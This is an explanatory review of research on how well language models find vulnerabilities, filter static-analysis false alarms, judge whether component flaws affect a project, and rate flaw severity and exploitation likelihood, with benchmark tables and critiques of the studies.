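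A model can miss the same flaw every time it is run. When Neef and colleagues tested models on WordPress plugins, Gemini 3.1 gave the same result in all three runs for 95% of the combinations of plugin and instructions, but it found the known flaw in only 48% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 was less consistent, at 75%, but found the known flaw more often.

Repeating a scan uncovers more flaws, up to a point. *The History Is the Detector* reports ten identical runs of its system on the image library Pillow, using the small model GPT-5 mini. On average, three runs found 76% of what all ten found, and five found 86%. But the code contained 21 vulnerabilities that became public later, and the system's earlier steps passed only 5 of them to the model for judgment. A typical run reported one of those five, and the ten runs together reported four. More runs could not have found the other 16, because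 the model never received them.

Different tools seem to disagree even more, although the evidence is thin. *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026) reports figures from the security vendor Contrast Security. Three AI scanners agreed on 5% of their findings in the same code, and one scanner run three times reproduced 17% of its own findings. Contrast also says that scanning two million lines cost about $315 in model fees, while sorting through the findings cost about $128,000.

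These percentages can't show whether low agreement means that most findings are false or that each tool finds different real flaws. In the study by Li and colleagues, Codex and Claude Code overlapped substantially on the known flaws. Together with Snyk's results, this suggests that much of the disagreement is about false alarms and less obvious problems. A team could use agreement between runs to decide what to check first, but it shouldn't dismiss a finding just because it appeared once.

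### Can a model tell flawed code from its repair?

A model may flag a function because it detects a flaw, or because the function resembles code that often has one. Researchers can tell which by showing the model the function before and after the repair. On the invoice page, for example, the two versions might differ only by a line that checks who owns the invoice. A model that flags both versions of every function has perfect recall but doesn't distinguish flawed code from repaired code.

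Older and smaller models did very badly on this test, which researchers have used since PrimeVul introduced such pairs. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that language models rarely judge both versions correctly. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) tested four off-the-shelf models, including Mistral-Small-24B, and each told the two versions apart in less than 6% of pairs.

A detector can score well on an ordinary test and still miss flaws in other code. Panebianco, Isgrò and colleagues, in *Guessing As A Service* (2025), tested a specialised detector that had 91% precision on the BigVul dataset. On a separate set of vulnerable functions and their repaired versions, it recognised none of the flaws. The inexpensive general models in the same study had a precision of only 30–46% on BigVul, although that figure is unreliable because many of the dataset's labels are wrong.

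Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set a harder standard in *Beyond True or False*. They gave ten models 114 pairs of code samples, each pair consisting of a real flaw and its repair, along with related code from elsewhere in the project. To succeed on a pair, a model had to identify the actual cause of the flaw and judge the repaired version correctly. Even Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1, two of the strongest models in the test, succeeded on fewer than 30% of pairs.

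The failures that Lu and colleagues counted include cases in which the model never identified the flaw. Their result therefore doesn't support their conclusion that a model that correctly identifies a flaw fails to understand its repair more than 70% of the time. The repaired code might also have other flaws, although the scoring partly allowed for this.

The models also reasoned less accurately after changes that don't affect what a program does. When the researchers renamed variables, added code that never runs and made similar changes to 100 simple programs, the average F1 score for correct reasoning fell from 53% to 27%. The flaws were still there, so the models must have been relying partly on how the code looked.

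The studies disagree about the kinds of errors models make. *Trusting the Tool* finds that its models almost never misread the structure of the code, so their mistakes come from misjudging what that structure means for security. Lu and colleagues found many errors both in following the code and in drawing conclusions from it. The difference may come from the models and questions used. Neither result necessarily applies to the best agents of late 2026, which can search a whole repository for missing context.

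A model can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Across the ten models, 30% of correct verdicts came with a mistaken explanation, according to an automated judge that agreed with human experts about 95% of the time. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a function vulnerable but attributed the flaw to a harmless line and described the line that contained it as "good practice". This would count as a success in most of the precision and recall figures for whole functions, but a developer who followed the explanation would change the wrong line and leave the vulnerability in place.

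## Can a model tell real warnings from false alarms?

When another tool has already reported a possible flaw, a model only has to decide whether that flaw is real, not search the whole project. Researchers have tested models on two such tasks: separating real warnings from false ones in the output of static analysers, and deciding whether a known flaw in a third-party software component affects the project that uses it. In both tasks, the best models remove most of the false alarms but often dismiss real flaws too.

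### Why analysers warn about harmless code

A static analyser can't work out everything a program might do, so it simplifies. If it can't rule out a dangerous path through the code, it usually reports the path, because its makers would rather raise a false alarm than miss a flaw. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, studied an analyser that Tencent built for its own code. In their dataset, 76% of its warnings were false. The share rises above 90% when counting the false alarms they left out because the surrounding code was missing.

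Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, ran the analyser CodeQL on vulnerable versions of 110 Java projects and reviewed 500 false alarms by hand. In 37% of them, CodeQL had missed a check or another limit that made the code safe. For example, a web request to the database software Apache Jena can name a dataset to delete, but the program first checks that the name is on its own list. Another 29% concerned code that attackers can't reach, such as tests and set-up scripts. In 28%, CodeQL had misidentified who could control a value or see the output. For instance, a request to the data platform Apache Kylin can influence a file name, but only administrators can send it.

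Many of these warnings describe the code correctly but are false because of where the code runs or who may use it, so a model that reads only the reported lines can't identify them as false. Sajadi and colleagues took 50 false alarms from each of ten rules, although one rule, about user input in log files, produced 60% of those rules' false alarms. The percentages therefore describe the sample and not CodeQL's warnings in general.

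### A dangerous branch that never runs

*Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) describes a false alarm that takes only arithmetic to resolve. A small test program reads a value from a visitor's cookie and later builds a database query. If (7 × 18) + 106 is greater than 200, which it always is, the program puts fixed, harmless text into the query. Otherwise, it would use the cookie value, which an attacker could control.

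Since 7 × 18 is 126, the sum is 232, and no input can change it. The program therefore always uses the harmless text and never runs the branch with the cookie. An analyser that treats both branches as possible will warn of SQL injection. A language model made the same mistake when it answered from a single prompt. It was right when it used SWE-agent, software that lets a model read files and run commands over several steps. The agent calculated the sum with a one-line program and concluded that the cookie's value could not reach the query.

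Recognizing other false alarms requires evidence from elsewhere in the project. One test program uses a weak form of encryption if its settings file doesn't specify any. The single-prompt model labeled the program flawed based on the weak default, but the agent opened the settings file and found that it specified stronger encryption. Xiong and Zhang examined 256 cases in which the agent corrected the single-prompt answer. In 51% of them, the agent had read at least one file besides the one in the warning.

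### Results on synthetic tests

Both programs come from the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs written to test analysers. Of these, 1,415 have a deliberate flaw and 1,325 are harmless. Xiong and Zhang ran four analysers, and at least one of them flagged 1,303 of the harmless programs (98%). The best of their nine combinations of model and agent software, Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent, removed about 1,220 of those false alarms (94%). The paper's abstract gives the starting rate as "over 92%", but that is roughly the size of the reduction.

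The researchers then gave the same agent the flawed programs. It completed 1,411 of them and wrongly dismissed 314 (22%).

The model's errors depended heavily on the type of flaw. It dismissed about 1% of the flaws that let an attacker inject database commands, system commands or scripts. But it dismissed 77% of the weak encryption flaws, 85% of the weak hashing flaws, 77% of the cases of a program mixing trusted and untrusted data, and half of the insecure cookie flaws. These last four types account for about 290 of the 314 errors. A model can recognise an injection flaw by following an input to a dangerous operation, whereas recognising weak encryption requires knowledge of which algorithms are outdated and a judgement about whether that matters.

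Some errors may be disagreements about what counts as a flaw. The benchmark labels a program with an outdated algorithm as vulnerable even if an attacker would gain nothing from it, and the agent sometimes treated such warnings as advice on good practice. A company that has to replace its outdated algorithms would still lose warnings it needs if the agent dismissed them.

Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroFalse*, used only CodeQL's warnings on the same benchmark, 525 false and 1,449 real by their count. They gave each model the data path CodeQL had reported, the relevant code and a short guide to that type of flaw. Judging from the published scores, Grok-4 removed about 85% of the false alarms and dismissed less than 1% of the real flaws. A small open model, gpt-oss-20b, removed 90% of the false alarms and dismissed about 5% of the real flaws. The guides may have helped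 keep wrong dismissals low. But they counted more real flaws than the 1,415 flawed programs in the benchmark, so the labels or the counting must be partly wrong.

Good results on these tests don't always carry over to other code. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost as well as Grok-4 on the benchmark, but on real projects it removed only 8 of 35 false alarms. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues (2026) tested three models on four hand-labelled sets of warnings that the models had not seen. The best F1 score ranged from 0.52 on one set to 0.96 on another. Having models debate each other, or taking the most common of several answers, usually didn't help.

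### Results on real software

The Tencent study is the only one here that uses a company's private code. Du and colleagues collected 433 warnings about the company's advertising software, which reviewers had sorted into 328 false alarms and 105 real bugs. The bugs were of three common types: using a null pointer, going outside the bounds of an array, and dividing by zero. Not all of them are security flaws. The most successful method, LLM4PFA, uses static analysis to find the conditions along a reported path, then has a model judge whether they can all be true at once. Some of the study's researchers had also developed LLM4PFA.

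The other results come from open-source projects. Xiong and Zhang randomly sampled 50 CodeQL warnings from Java projects and another 50 from five C and C++ projects. Iranmanesh and colleagues used 58 warnings from seven Java projects. The table shows selected results. Its case counts come from the published percentages, and some totals are smaller because not every run gave a usable answer.

| Study and code | Model | False alarms removed | Real flaws or bugs dismissed |
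|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, Tencent | GPT-4o with LLM4PFA | 322 of 328 (98%) | 26 of 105 (25%) |
| Du and colleagues, Tencent | Claude Opus 4 with LLM4PFA | 309 of 328 (94%) | 13 of 105 (12%) |
| Xiong and Zhang, Java | GPT-5 in OpenHands | 28 of 30 (93%) | 12 of 18 (67%) |
| Xiong and Zhang, Java | Claude Sonnet 4 in OpenHands | 21 of 31 (68%) | 2 of 19 (11%) |
| Xiong and Zhang, C/C++ | Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent | 21 of 22 (95%) | 1 of 28 (4%) |
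| Iranmanesh and colleagues, Java | GPT-5 | 32 of 35 (91%) | 0 of 23 (0%) |
| Iranmanesh and colleagues, Java | gpt-oss-20b | 33 of 35 (94%) | 5 of 23 (22%) |
| Iranmanesh and colleagues, Java | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 of 35 (23%) | 0 of 23 (0%) |

The share of false alarms removed is a poor measure of safety. GPT-5 in OpenHands, another agent program, had one of the highest shares in the table but also dismissed two thirds of the real flaws.

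At Tencent, 93% of GPT-4o's dismissals were correct, but most of the warnings were false to begin with, and the wrong dismissals included a quarter of all the real bugs. Claude Opus 4 left people about 26 more warnings to read than GPT-4o did and kept 13 more real bugs. Tencent's reviewers need about ten minutes per warning, so reading the extra warnings would take a little over four hours, which seems worthwhile for 13 more bugs.

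Du and colleagues tested four models with LLM4PFA, and none kept at least 90% of real bugs, the minimum they report the company expects. Their conclusion that a model could replace at least one round of manual review "without compromising reliability" is therefore too strong. They make a better case for using models as assistants, because reviewers who had a model's explanation took about three minutes per warning and the explanations were useful even when partly wrong.

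GPT-5 dismissed none of the 23 real flaws in Iranmanesh and colleagues' Java study, but 12 of 18 in Xiong and Zhang's. The studies used different definitions of a real warning, which probably explains much of the gap. Iranmanesh and colleagues counted a warning as real if it matched a published vulnerability that developers had fixed. In Xiong and Zhang's Java sample, only 2 of the 19 real warnings matched a published fix. One of the researchers judged the rest and accepted a warning if it described the code accurately, so GPT-5 may have dismissed some warnings that were accurate but harmless. The instructions and software also differed. Both samples are small, and even zero errors in 23 is compatible with a true error rate of up to 15%.

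Matching warnings to fixes has the usual weakness of scoring against known flaws, because a model that dismissed a real but unlisted flaw would have been marked correct. Feiglin and Dar (2026) face the same difficulty in *SastBench*, a benchmark that combines known vulnerabilities with filtered analyser warnings, which they call "approximate" false positives.

The low error rate on C and C++ code may not hold for security flaws alone. The CodeQL rules in that sample covered unused variables and suspicious comments as well as more dangerous mistakes, so some of the 28 "real" warnings may have had nothing to do with security.

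That sample does show why agents can do better than a single prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 recognised 21 of the 22 false alarms when it worked as an agent, but 8 when given a single prompt. When Xiong and Zhang put the files the agent had opened into a single prompt, the model again recognised only 8. The gain must therefore have come from investigating step by step, rather than from having the right files.

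Investigating a warning can also make a model's judgment worse. On the OWASP Benchmark, DeepSeek Chat removed slightly more false alarms when given a single prompt than when run as an agent. All 145 warnings that it judged correctly without SWE-agent but incorrectly with it were false alarms that it came to call real flaws. The agent had gone from checking the warning to looking for anything wrong with the program, such as an error message that revealed too much.

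*Trusting the Tool* points out that studies of this kind measure only the end result, not how a model responds when the analyser's evidence is wrong. A model might therefore score well by agreeing with an analyser that happens to be accurate.

### Known flaws in borrowed components

Most software includes components that other people wrote. Suppose the office-supplies company uses a library to turn invoices into PDF files, and somebody publishes a flaw in the library's function for reading fonts. Scanners that compare component names and version numbers will flag the company's application. But the application is safe from this flaw if it never calls the function, or if the flaw requires a setting the company has left off.

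*VEX-BENCH* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can make this judgment. Its 75 cases come from popular open-source projects in Go, Java and Python, and each pairs a project with a known flaw in one of its components. Security experts judged that the flaw affected the project in 22 cases and did not in the other 53. Each model received the project's source code and the flaw's public identifier, and had to find out the rest by searching the web and the code. Half of the cases had more than 270,000 lines of code.

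The researchers tested nine models three times each, along with two ordinary scanners. The table converts some of the average scores into approximate numbers of cases. The last column counts a "not affected" answer as correct only if the model also gave the right reason.

| Method | Affected projects found | False alarms | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16 of 22 | 2 of 53 | 89% | 78% |
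| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19 of 22 | 6 of 53 | 88% | 76% |
| GLM-5.1 | 15 of 22 | 4 of 53 | 84% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9 of 22 | 5 of 53 | 73% | 59% |
| OSV-Scanner | 17 of 22 | 45 of 53 | 33% | not applicable |
| Always "not affected" | 0 of 22 | 0 of 53 | 71% | 51% |

Answering "not affected" every time would be right in 71% of cases but would find no affected projects. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found nine affected projects but scored only two percentage points higher. Always answering "not affected" and giving the most common reason, that the project never calls the vulnerable function, would score 51% on the stricter measure.

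The best models raised far fewer false alarms than OSV-Scanner, which raised 45. A team using GPT-5.5 would have about 18 projects to update, compared with 62 using the scanner. GPT-5.5 would miss about 6 projects that needed an update, while the scanner missed 5. Claude Opus 4.6 missed only about 3 but raised about 4 more false alarms than GPT-5.5. For most security teams that would be better, but a difference of three projects out of 22 could easily be chance.

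### Why the right reason is harder than the right verdict

The benchmark gives four possible reasons why a project is not affected. The project may lack the vulnerable component or never call the vulnerable function. The flaw may require a setting that is off by default, or an environment that the project doesn't use, such as a particular operating system.

In about 8 of the 75 cases, GPT-5.5 correctly answered "not affected" but gave a different reason from the experts. A model can reach the right verdict from a general impression that the component plays a minor role, but to give the right reason it has to identify what prevents the attack.

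A company needs to record the correct reason a flaw can't be exploited so that it watches for the change that would make it exploitable. If the office-supplies company is safe because its application never calls the font function, that change is a programmer adding a call. If it is safe because a setting is off, the change is somebody switching it on.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. Several reasons can be true at once, so Shi and colleagues put them in a fixed order and accepted only the first that applied. GPT-5.5 often answered that a setting was off when the official answer was that the project never calls the function. The researchers reviewed five such cases and found both explanations valid in four. In those four, nothing called the function by default, but changing a setting would have activated the part of the program that did.

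The models also had twelve answers to choose from, although the benchmark used only five. The other seven, including "uncertain", counted as failures, so a model that answered "uncertain" scored no better than one that guessed wrong. That is a strange incentive for a security task, since a team would want a person to review the uncertain cases.

The researchers analysed four models in detail, and most of those models' errors involved either projects that really were affected or projects that never call the vulnerable function. Claude Opus 4.6 often called the second kind vulnerable, apparently treating the presence of the component as enough. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made about as many errors on one kind as on the other. Its wrong dismissals of affected projects are more worrying than its false alarms, because they leave a vulnerable component in place.

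### How far did the experts agree?

Five annotators judged which of the 75 projects were vulnerable by reading the code and the published descriptions of the flaws, without attacking any of the projects. They spent about 30 minutes on each case. Before dividing up the work, all five independently labelled the same 15 cases. Their agreement was 0.667 on Fleiss' kappa, which works for more than two raters.

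To calculate it, researchers look at every pair of raters. Five raters make ten pairs. If four of them choose "not affected" and one chooses "affected", six of the ten pairs agree, so agreement on that case is 60%. The average over all cases is the observed agreement. The agreement expected by chance depends on how often the raters use each label overall. The formula is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

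As with Cohen's kappa, 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so the annotators' score of 0.667 is two thirds of the way from chance to perfect. For example, if chance alone would give 40% agreement, a score of 0.667 would mean they agreed 80% of the time.

This is fairly good for a difficult judgment, but it means that experts working alone often reached different answers. The annotators then discussed their disagreements and settled on common criteria. For the remaining cases, one person chose a label and at least one other reviewed it. The reviewers confirmed 88% of the labels, although someone who can see a colleague's answer may be inclined to accept it. The final labels are probably better than the first attempts, but some of the 22 "affected" projects may not be exploitable. Shi and colleagues note that the labels assume documented or default settings, because source code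 can't show how people have set up a program.

### When a real warning disappears

Proving that a warning is real is easier in principle than proving that it is false. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single run in which the error occurs proves a warning is real. Proving it false requires ruling out every run that could trigger the error. A model can give a convincing explanation of why a warning is false without doing this.

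One example is a real flaw in an Android sound driver that both a model-based filter and human reviewers had overlooked. Just before the suspicious operation, the program rejects any number above a limit, but negative numbers pass this check. When the program then converts a negative number to a shorter format, the result can be a positive number above the limit. The code around the warning looks safe because it includes the check but doesn't show that the number can be negative. The number is defined in another part of the system.

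Li, Zhou and colleagues tested filters on 200 warnings about Android drivers, 40 of them confirmed bugs. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision, the filters dismissed 11 to 18 of the 40 bugs, depending on the method. In the researchers' own system, Evident, the model instead writes a small program that recreates the circumstances around the suspicious code. A conventional analyser then checks whether the error can occur in that program for any permitted input, and other checks look for signs that the model has left out inputs or steps that matter. Evident dismisses a warning only if the program passes these checks and the analyser rules the error out.

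With GPT-5.5, Evident removed 102 of the 160 false alarms and dismissed none of the 40 bugs. The filters that let the model decide were 2 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate overall because they removed more false alarms. A team that chose its filter by accuracy would therefore pick one that dismissed more than a quarter of the bugs. Evident could still dismiss a real bug, since its checks can miss a mistake in the small program, and no errors in 40 cases is compatible with a true error rate of up to 9%.

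A team could also correct the analyser's rules instead of judging each warning separately. Sajadi and colleagues rewrote CodeQL's rules to recognise the harmless patterns they had found. Anyone can inspect such a rule and get the same result each time they run it. The new rules removed 82% of the 500 false alarms the researchers had studied but only 16% of the reports in the full dataset, because many of the patterns were specific to one project. The rules also hid real flaws, removing 7 of 56 reports of known vulnerabilities.

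When a developer dismisses a warning, the dismissal can stay in place after the code changes. Xiong and Zhang cite a finding that 51% of the instructions developers had added to silence warnings no longer silenced anything, because the code had changed. A leftover instruction can later hide a new, real flaw in the same place.

A filter cannot recover a flaw that the analyser never reported. In the Java projects that Sajadi and colleagues studied, the ten original CodeQL rules detected only 7 of the 81 known vulnerabilities they should have covered, so even a filter that kept every real warning would miss the other 74.

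To catch wrong dismissals, Tencent has a second person review every warning that the first reviewer calls false. A team without the staff for this could check a random sample of the dismissed warnings. This works better than sampling all the code an analyser didn't flag, because real flaws are more common among the dismissed warnings. GPT-4o dismissed about 348 of the Tencent warnings, including 26 real bugs. A random sample of 50 would take about eight hours to review and would contain about four of those bugs on average, with only a 2% chance of containing none. If a better filter got only 1% of its dismissals wrong, a sample of 50 would contain no real bugs about 60% of the time.

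## Can a model judge how serious a flaw is and whether it will be attacked?

Once a team has separated the real flaws from the false alarms, it has to decide which to fix first. That depends on severity, which is how bad a successful attack would be, and on how likely an attack is. A flaw can rank high on one and low on the other. For example, a flaw that gives an attacker full control may be in a program that hardly anyone uses, while criminals exploit a moderate flaw in a popular website plugin every day.

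Language models can estimate a flaw's severity from a written description, though they tend to overestimate it. There is much less evidence that they can predict whether a flaw will be attacked.

### How a severity score works

The usual severity score is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains it. An assessor rates the flaw on eight metrics. Four describe how hard the attack is: where the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether another user has to do something. Three describe the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The eighth, scope, is whether the attack affects anything outside the security authority of the vulnerable component.

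Each answer has a fixed weight. Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *From Description to Score*, give the formula for the first four:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

The invoice page is open to the internet (0.85), the attack is simple (0.77), it needs an ordinary customer account (0.62), and no other user has to do anything (0.85). CVSS multiplies these four weights together and then by 8.22 to get 2.835. The flaw affects only confidentiality, and a high loss of confidentiality has a weight of 0.56, which CVSS multiplies by 6.42 to get 3.595. The two results add up to 6.43, which CVSS rounds up to 6.5. That score is Medium, which runs from 4.0 to 6.9. High runs from 7.0 to 8.9, and Critical starts at 9.0.

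An assessor who overlooks the login requirement would score the flaw 7.5, which is High, while one who considers the leaked invoices only a limited loss would score it 4.3. "Exploitability" in this formula means only how easy the attack is, and the score does not estimate whether anyone will try it.

NIST analysts used to score nearly every published vulnerability for the US National Vulnerability Database. Since April 15, 2026, they have scored only priority cases, such as flaws that CISA lists as exploited, according to *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (Dixit, Dong and Li, 2026). Many new flaws therefore have no official score, which makes automatic scoring more attractive.

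### How an attack forecast works

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also from FIRST, estimates the probability that someone will exploit a published vulnerability in the next 30 days. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025), its machine-learning model uses the vendor, the flaw's age, words in its description, its CVSS metrics, online mentions and whether exploit code is public. The forecast changes daily. It doesn't account for how much damage an attack would do or what defences a particular company has.

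EPSS covers only published vulnerabilities. It has no forecast for a flaw in the invoice page, which is part of the company's own application, or for a flaw that a model has just found and nobody has announced. A team would need another forecast for these flaws, and a language model is an obvious candidate to make it.

Koscinski and colleagues compared EPSS, CVSS and two other systems on 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed over four months, and found very little agreement among them. This doesn't mean that any of them is wrong, because such systems can disagree by measuring different aspects of risk (*When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, 2026).

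### How accurate are models' severity ratings?

Jafarikhah and colleagues gave six models more than 31,000 short public descriptions of vulnerabilities and asked them to rate each one on the eight CVSS metrics. Dixit and colleagues gave a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, extra training on vulnerabilities from 2022 and 2023, then tested it on those from 2024. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models on the full reports that outside researchers send to companies in the hope of a reward.

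| Study | Input | Result | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jafarikhah and colleagues | Over 31,000 short descriptions | GPT-5: 79% of metrics correct | 57%, from always giving the most common value |
| Dixit and colleagues | 36,325 short descriptions | Phi-3.5-mini with extra training: 70% of severity levels correct | 67%, from a method based on word counts |
| Feng and colleagues | 240 full reports | GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B: 50% of severity levels correct | 39%, from always answering "Medium" |

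GPT-5's 79% accuracy on individual metrics overstates how reliably it scores a vulnerability, because one wrong metric can change the score. If its errors were independent, it would get all eight metrics right for about 15% of vulnerabilities. The true share is probably higher, since errors tend to fall on the same difficult cases. The trained Phi-3.5-mini got all eight right in 49% of cases, and its scores were off by 0.85 points on average.

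That model rated 7,568 vulnerabilities Critical, compared with 4,800 in the official database, and fewer than half of its Critical ratings were correct. It also gave a lower rating to 23% of the vulnerabilities that the database rated Critical. A team that used these ratings would treat thousands of less serious flaws as emergencies and be late in fixing some of the most serious ones.

Low-severity flaws were the hardest to recognise. Phi-3.5-mini identified 11% of them. When Feng and colleagues included a worked example in the instructions, none of their models recognised more than 1 of the 25 Low reports. Feng and colleagues explain convincingly that one plausible route to serious harm is enough for a high score, but a low score requires ruling out every worse route, and a report rarely has enough information for that.

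They also found that models treat possible harm as if it had happened. One report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files and possibly gain further access. The official rating was no loss of confidentiality, because the attack didn't disclose any data, but every model that gave a usable answer rated the loss as high.

However, not every setup was biased upward. All of them overestimated at least 45% of the reports, but one underestimated 48%, so its errors must have been fairly balanced. The eight models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and the researchers tried current models on only four reports.

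In one of those four, the reporter showed that a website let users change an account's email address without entering a password. Claude Opus 5.5 reasoned that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, which the reporter had not claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. When the researchers rearranged the report to separate what the test had shown from what might follow, the score fell to 4.2. The official database scored it 3.5. But the company and the reporter had agreed on 8.1, so by their standard the model's first score was too low.

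The two published ratings differed on three of the four reports, so no model could agree with both on those three. Jafarikhah and colleagues cite a study in which 68% of participants changed their own CVSS ratings when they assessed the same vulnerabilities again. Some of the answers counted as model errors are therefore reasonable disagreements, but nobody has measured how many.

Missing information probably causes some of the errors too. All six models that Jafarikhah and colleagues tested gave the wrong availability rating for the same 29% of vulnerabilities, and combining their answers raised the average accuracy by only one percentage point. Adding each vulnerability's public identifier improved the scores a lot, but only because the models could then recall the published answer.

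Some models choose the metrics correctly but get the arithmetic wrong, an error that is easy to remove by having ordinary software calculate the score. For Phi-3.5-mini without extra training, this raised the share of correct severity levels from 21% to 44%, although the average error in points grew.

### Severity ratings in Anthropic's public ledger

Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws its models have found in open-source software, with severity ratings from Claude and from people. The model had often run the code as well as read it, so its ratings are not based on reading alone. They are still useful because people rated many of the same findings. Three sets of figures from 2026 give very different impressions.

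*Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update from Anthropic, covers 1,752 findings that Claude Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Outside security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic itself, reviewed the findings and kept that rating for 1,094 (62.4%). Another 493 were real vulnerabilities but less severe, and 165 weren't valid. Reviewers kept the rating for 69% of the real vulnerabilities.

A few months later, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that Claude had rated 91.5% of the findings high or critical, while the software's maintainers put only 51.3% in those categories. He doesn't give the number of findings, but these overall shares imply that the maintainers also chose high or critical for between 47% and 56% of the findings Claude rated that way.

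The third comparison comes from the ledger's dashboard, where Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude and the outside firms gave exactly the same rating to 88% of 1,868 findings as of November 2. Based on the published counts, Claude rated 1,430 findings high or critical, and the firms kept 1,373 of them at one of those two ratings.

| Comparison | Who checked the rating | High or critical ratings upheld |
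|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Outside firms, sometimes Anthropic | 62%, or 69% of valid findings |
| VulnCheck | Maintainers | 47–56% |
| November 2026 | Outside firms | 96% |

The rise from 69% to 96% may overstate how much Claude's ratings improved. The November figures cover only findings on the ledger, fewer than a third of the roughly 6,000 that the firms had confirmed by then. Anthropic prioritizes reporting critical and high-severity flaws, so a finding that a firm lowers from high to medium is more likely to be waiting in the queue and missing from the comparison. The firms may also have seen Claude's rating before choosing their own, which would tend to increase agreement.

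Even in this favourable sample, Claude's wrong ratings were mostly too high. They were above the firm's rating in 169 cases and below it in 56. The firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 "critical" ratings (56%) and lowered most of the others to "high".

VulnCheck's sample is selective in a different way, because it includes only findings that maintainers had rated. Maintainers who respond quickly and publish ratings may not be typical. Garrity also complains that the ledger omits the CVSS metrics behind each rating, so outsiders can't tell whether Claude misjudged the ease of an attack, the harm or something else.

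Maintainers may also have good reasons to give lower ratings. Anthropic explains that projects often have their own severity rules, which Claude doesn't see, so "what one maintainer rates as critical another may rate as low". A maintainer may know that people rarely switch on the affected feature, or that the documentation warns against using it with untrusted files. The curl team rejected reports for similar reasons.

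Other reasons have less to do with the flaw. A high rating can mean an emergency release, a public notice and worried users, which is a lot of work for volunteers. The maintainer of a library also can't know how every application uses it, and may underestimate the damage in some. Maintainers' ratings are useful evidence but not a neutral standard. The other two parties' figures aren't neutral either, since Anthropic benefits from impressive findings and VulnCheck sells data for deciding which flaws to fix.

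### Can a model predict which flaws attackers will use?

In *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization*, Ullah, Khan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 studies, only four of which dealt with predicting exploitation. They describe those results as competitive but qualified, and say any advantage over older methods varies with the period tested. They consider severity ratings more accurate than exploitation predictions.

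Predictions of attacks are also harder to test fairly. A model's training data may include which older flaws attackers used, and Ullah and colleagues point out that a random split of vulnerabilities from one period can't show how the model would do on future ones. Studies also differ in what they count as the correct answer, and some use EPSS scores. A model that matches those scores has learned to reproduce a forecast, which may be wrong.

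Direct comparisons between language models and EPSS are hard to find. A fair one would record both forecasts on the day a flaw becomes public, before the outcome is known, and check several months later whether the flaw was attacked. Until someone does this on a large scale, there is little reason to prefer a language model's forecast for a flaw that has an EPSS score.

*Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) cites research in which EPSS was much better than CVSS at selecting the flaws that attackers went on to use. But Koscinski and colleagues conclude that EPSS rarely predicted exploitation. Fewer than 20% of the exploited flaws they examined ever had an EPSS forecast above 50% before CISA listed them as exploited.

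That conclusion is too harsh, because 50% is a very high threshold for a 30-day forecast of a rare event. A flaw with a 10% forecast would deserve urgent attention if most others were below 1%. EPSS also can't warn defenders in time when attacks begin on or before the day a flaw is published. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that this happened with 23% of the exploited flaws VulnCheck recorded in the first half of 2026.

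### Microsoft's Exploitability Index

People made official forecasts of this kind long before language models. In 2008, Microsoft introduced its Exploitability Index, which rates flaws in its own products when it announces them. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), the paper that proposed EPSS, describes the index's scale as running from 0, for "exploitation detected", to 3, for "exploitation unlikely". Only the ratings from 1 to 3 are forecasts, since 0 records attacks that have already happened.

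Microsoft's analysts have the source code and know the products well, which gives them advantages over outside forecasters. But Microsoft kept its method secret, so nobody else could check the reasoning or apply it to other software. A rating such as "unlikely" also has no probability attached, so it is hard to say how many attacks would prove it wrong.

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), a later paper on EPSS, cites research showing that vendor ratings of this kind are limited as predictors of exploitation. That finding is a reason for caution, but it doesn't give an error rate, and both papers promote a competing system. The index therefore shows that experts will make such forecasts without waiting for attacks, but it doesn't provide a human accuracy figure for models to beat. The "Exploitability Index" that Koscinski and colleagues tested is an unrelated academic score.

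### How many flaws do attackers use?

According to CISA, attackers have historically exploited less than 4% of known vulnerabilities. VulnCheck recorded 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number of vulnerabilities published in that period. Some of the 495 were published earlier, so the 1.4% is not the share of new flaws that attackers exploited.

Garrity also found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities discovered with AI (1.3%). With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 0.7% to 2.2%. The rate will probably rise, because many of these flaws were recent and attacks often come to light months or years after publication. There is no sign in these figures that attackers prefer flaws found with AI, but it is too early to rule that out.

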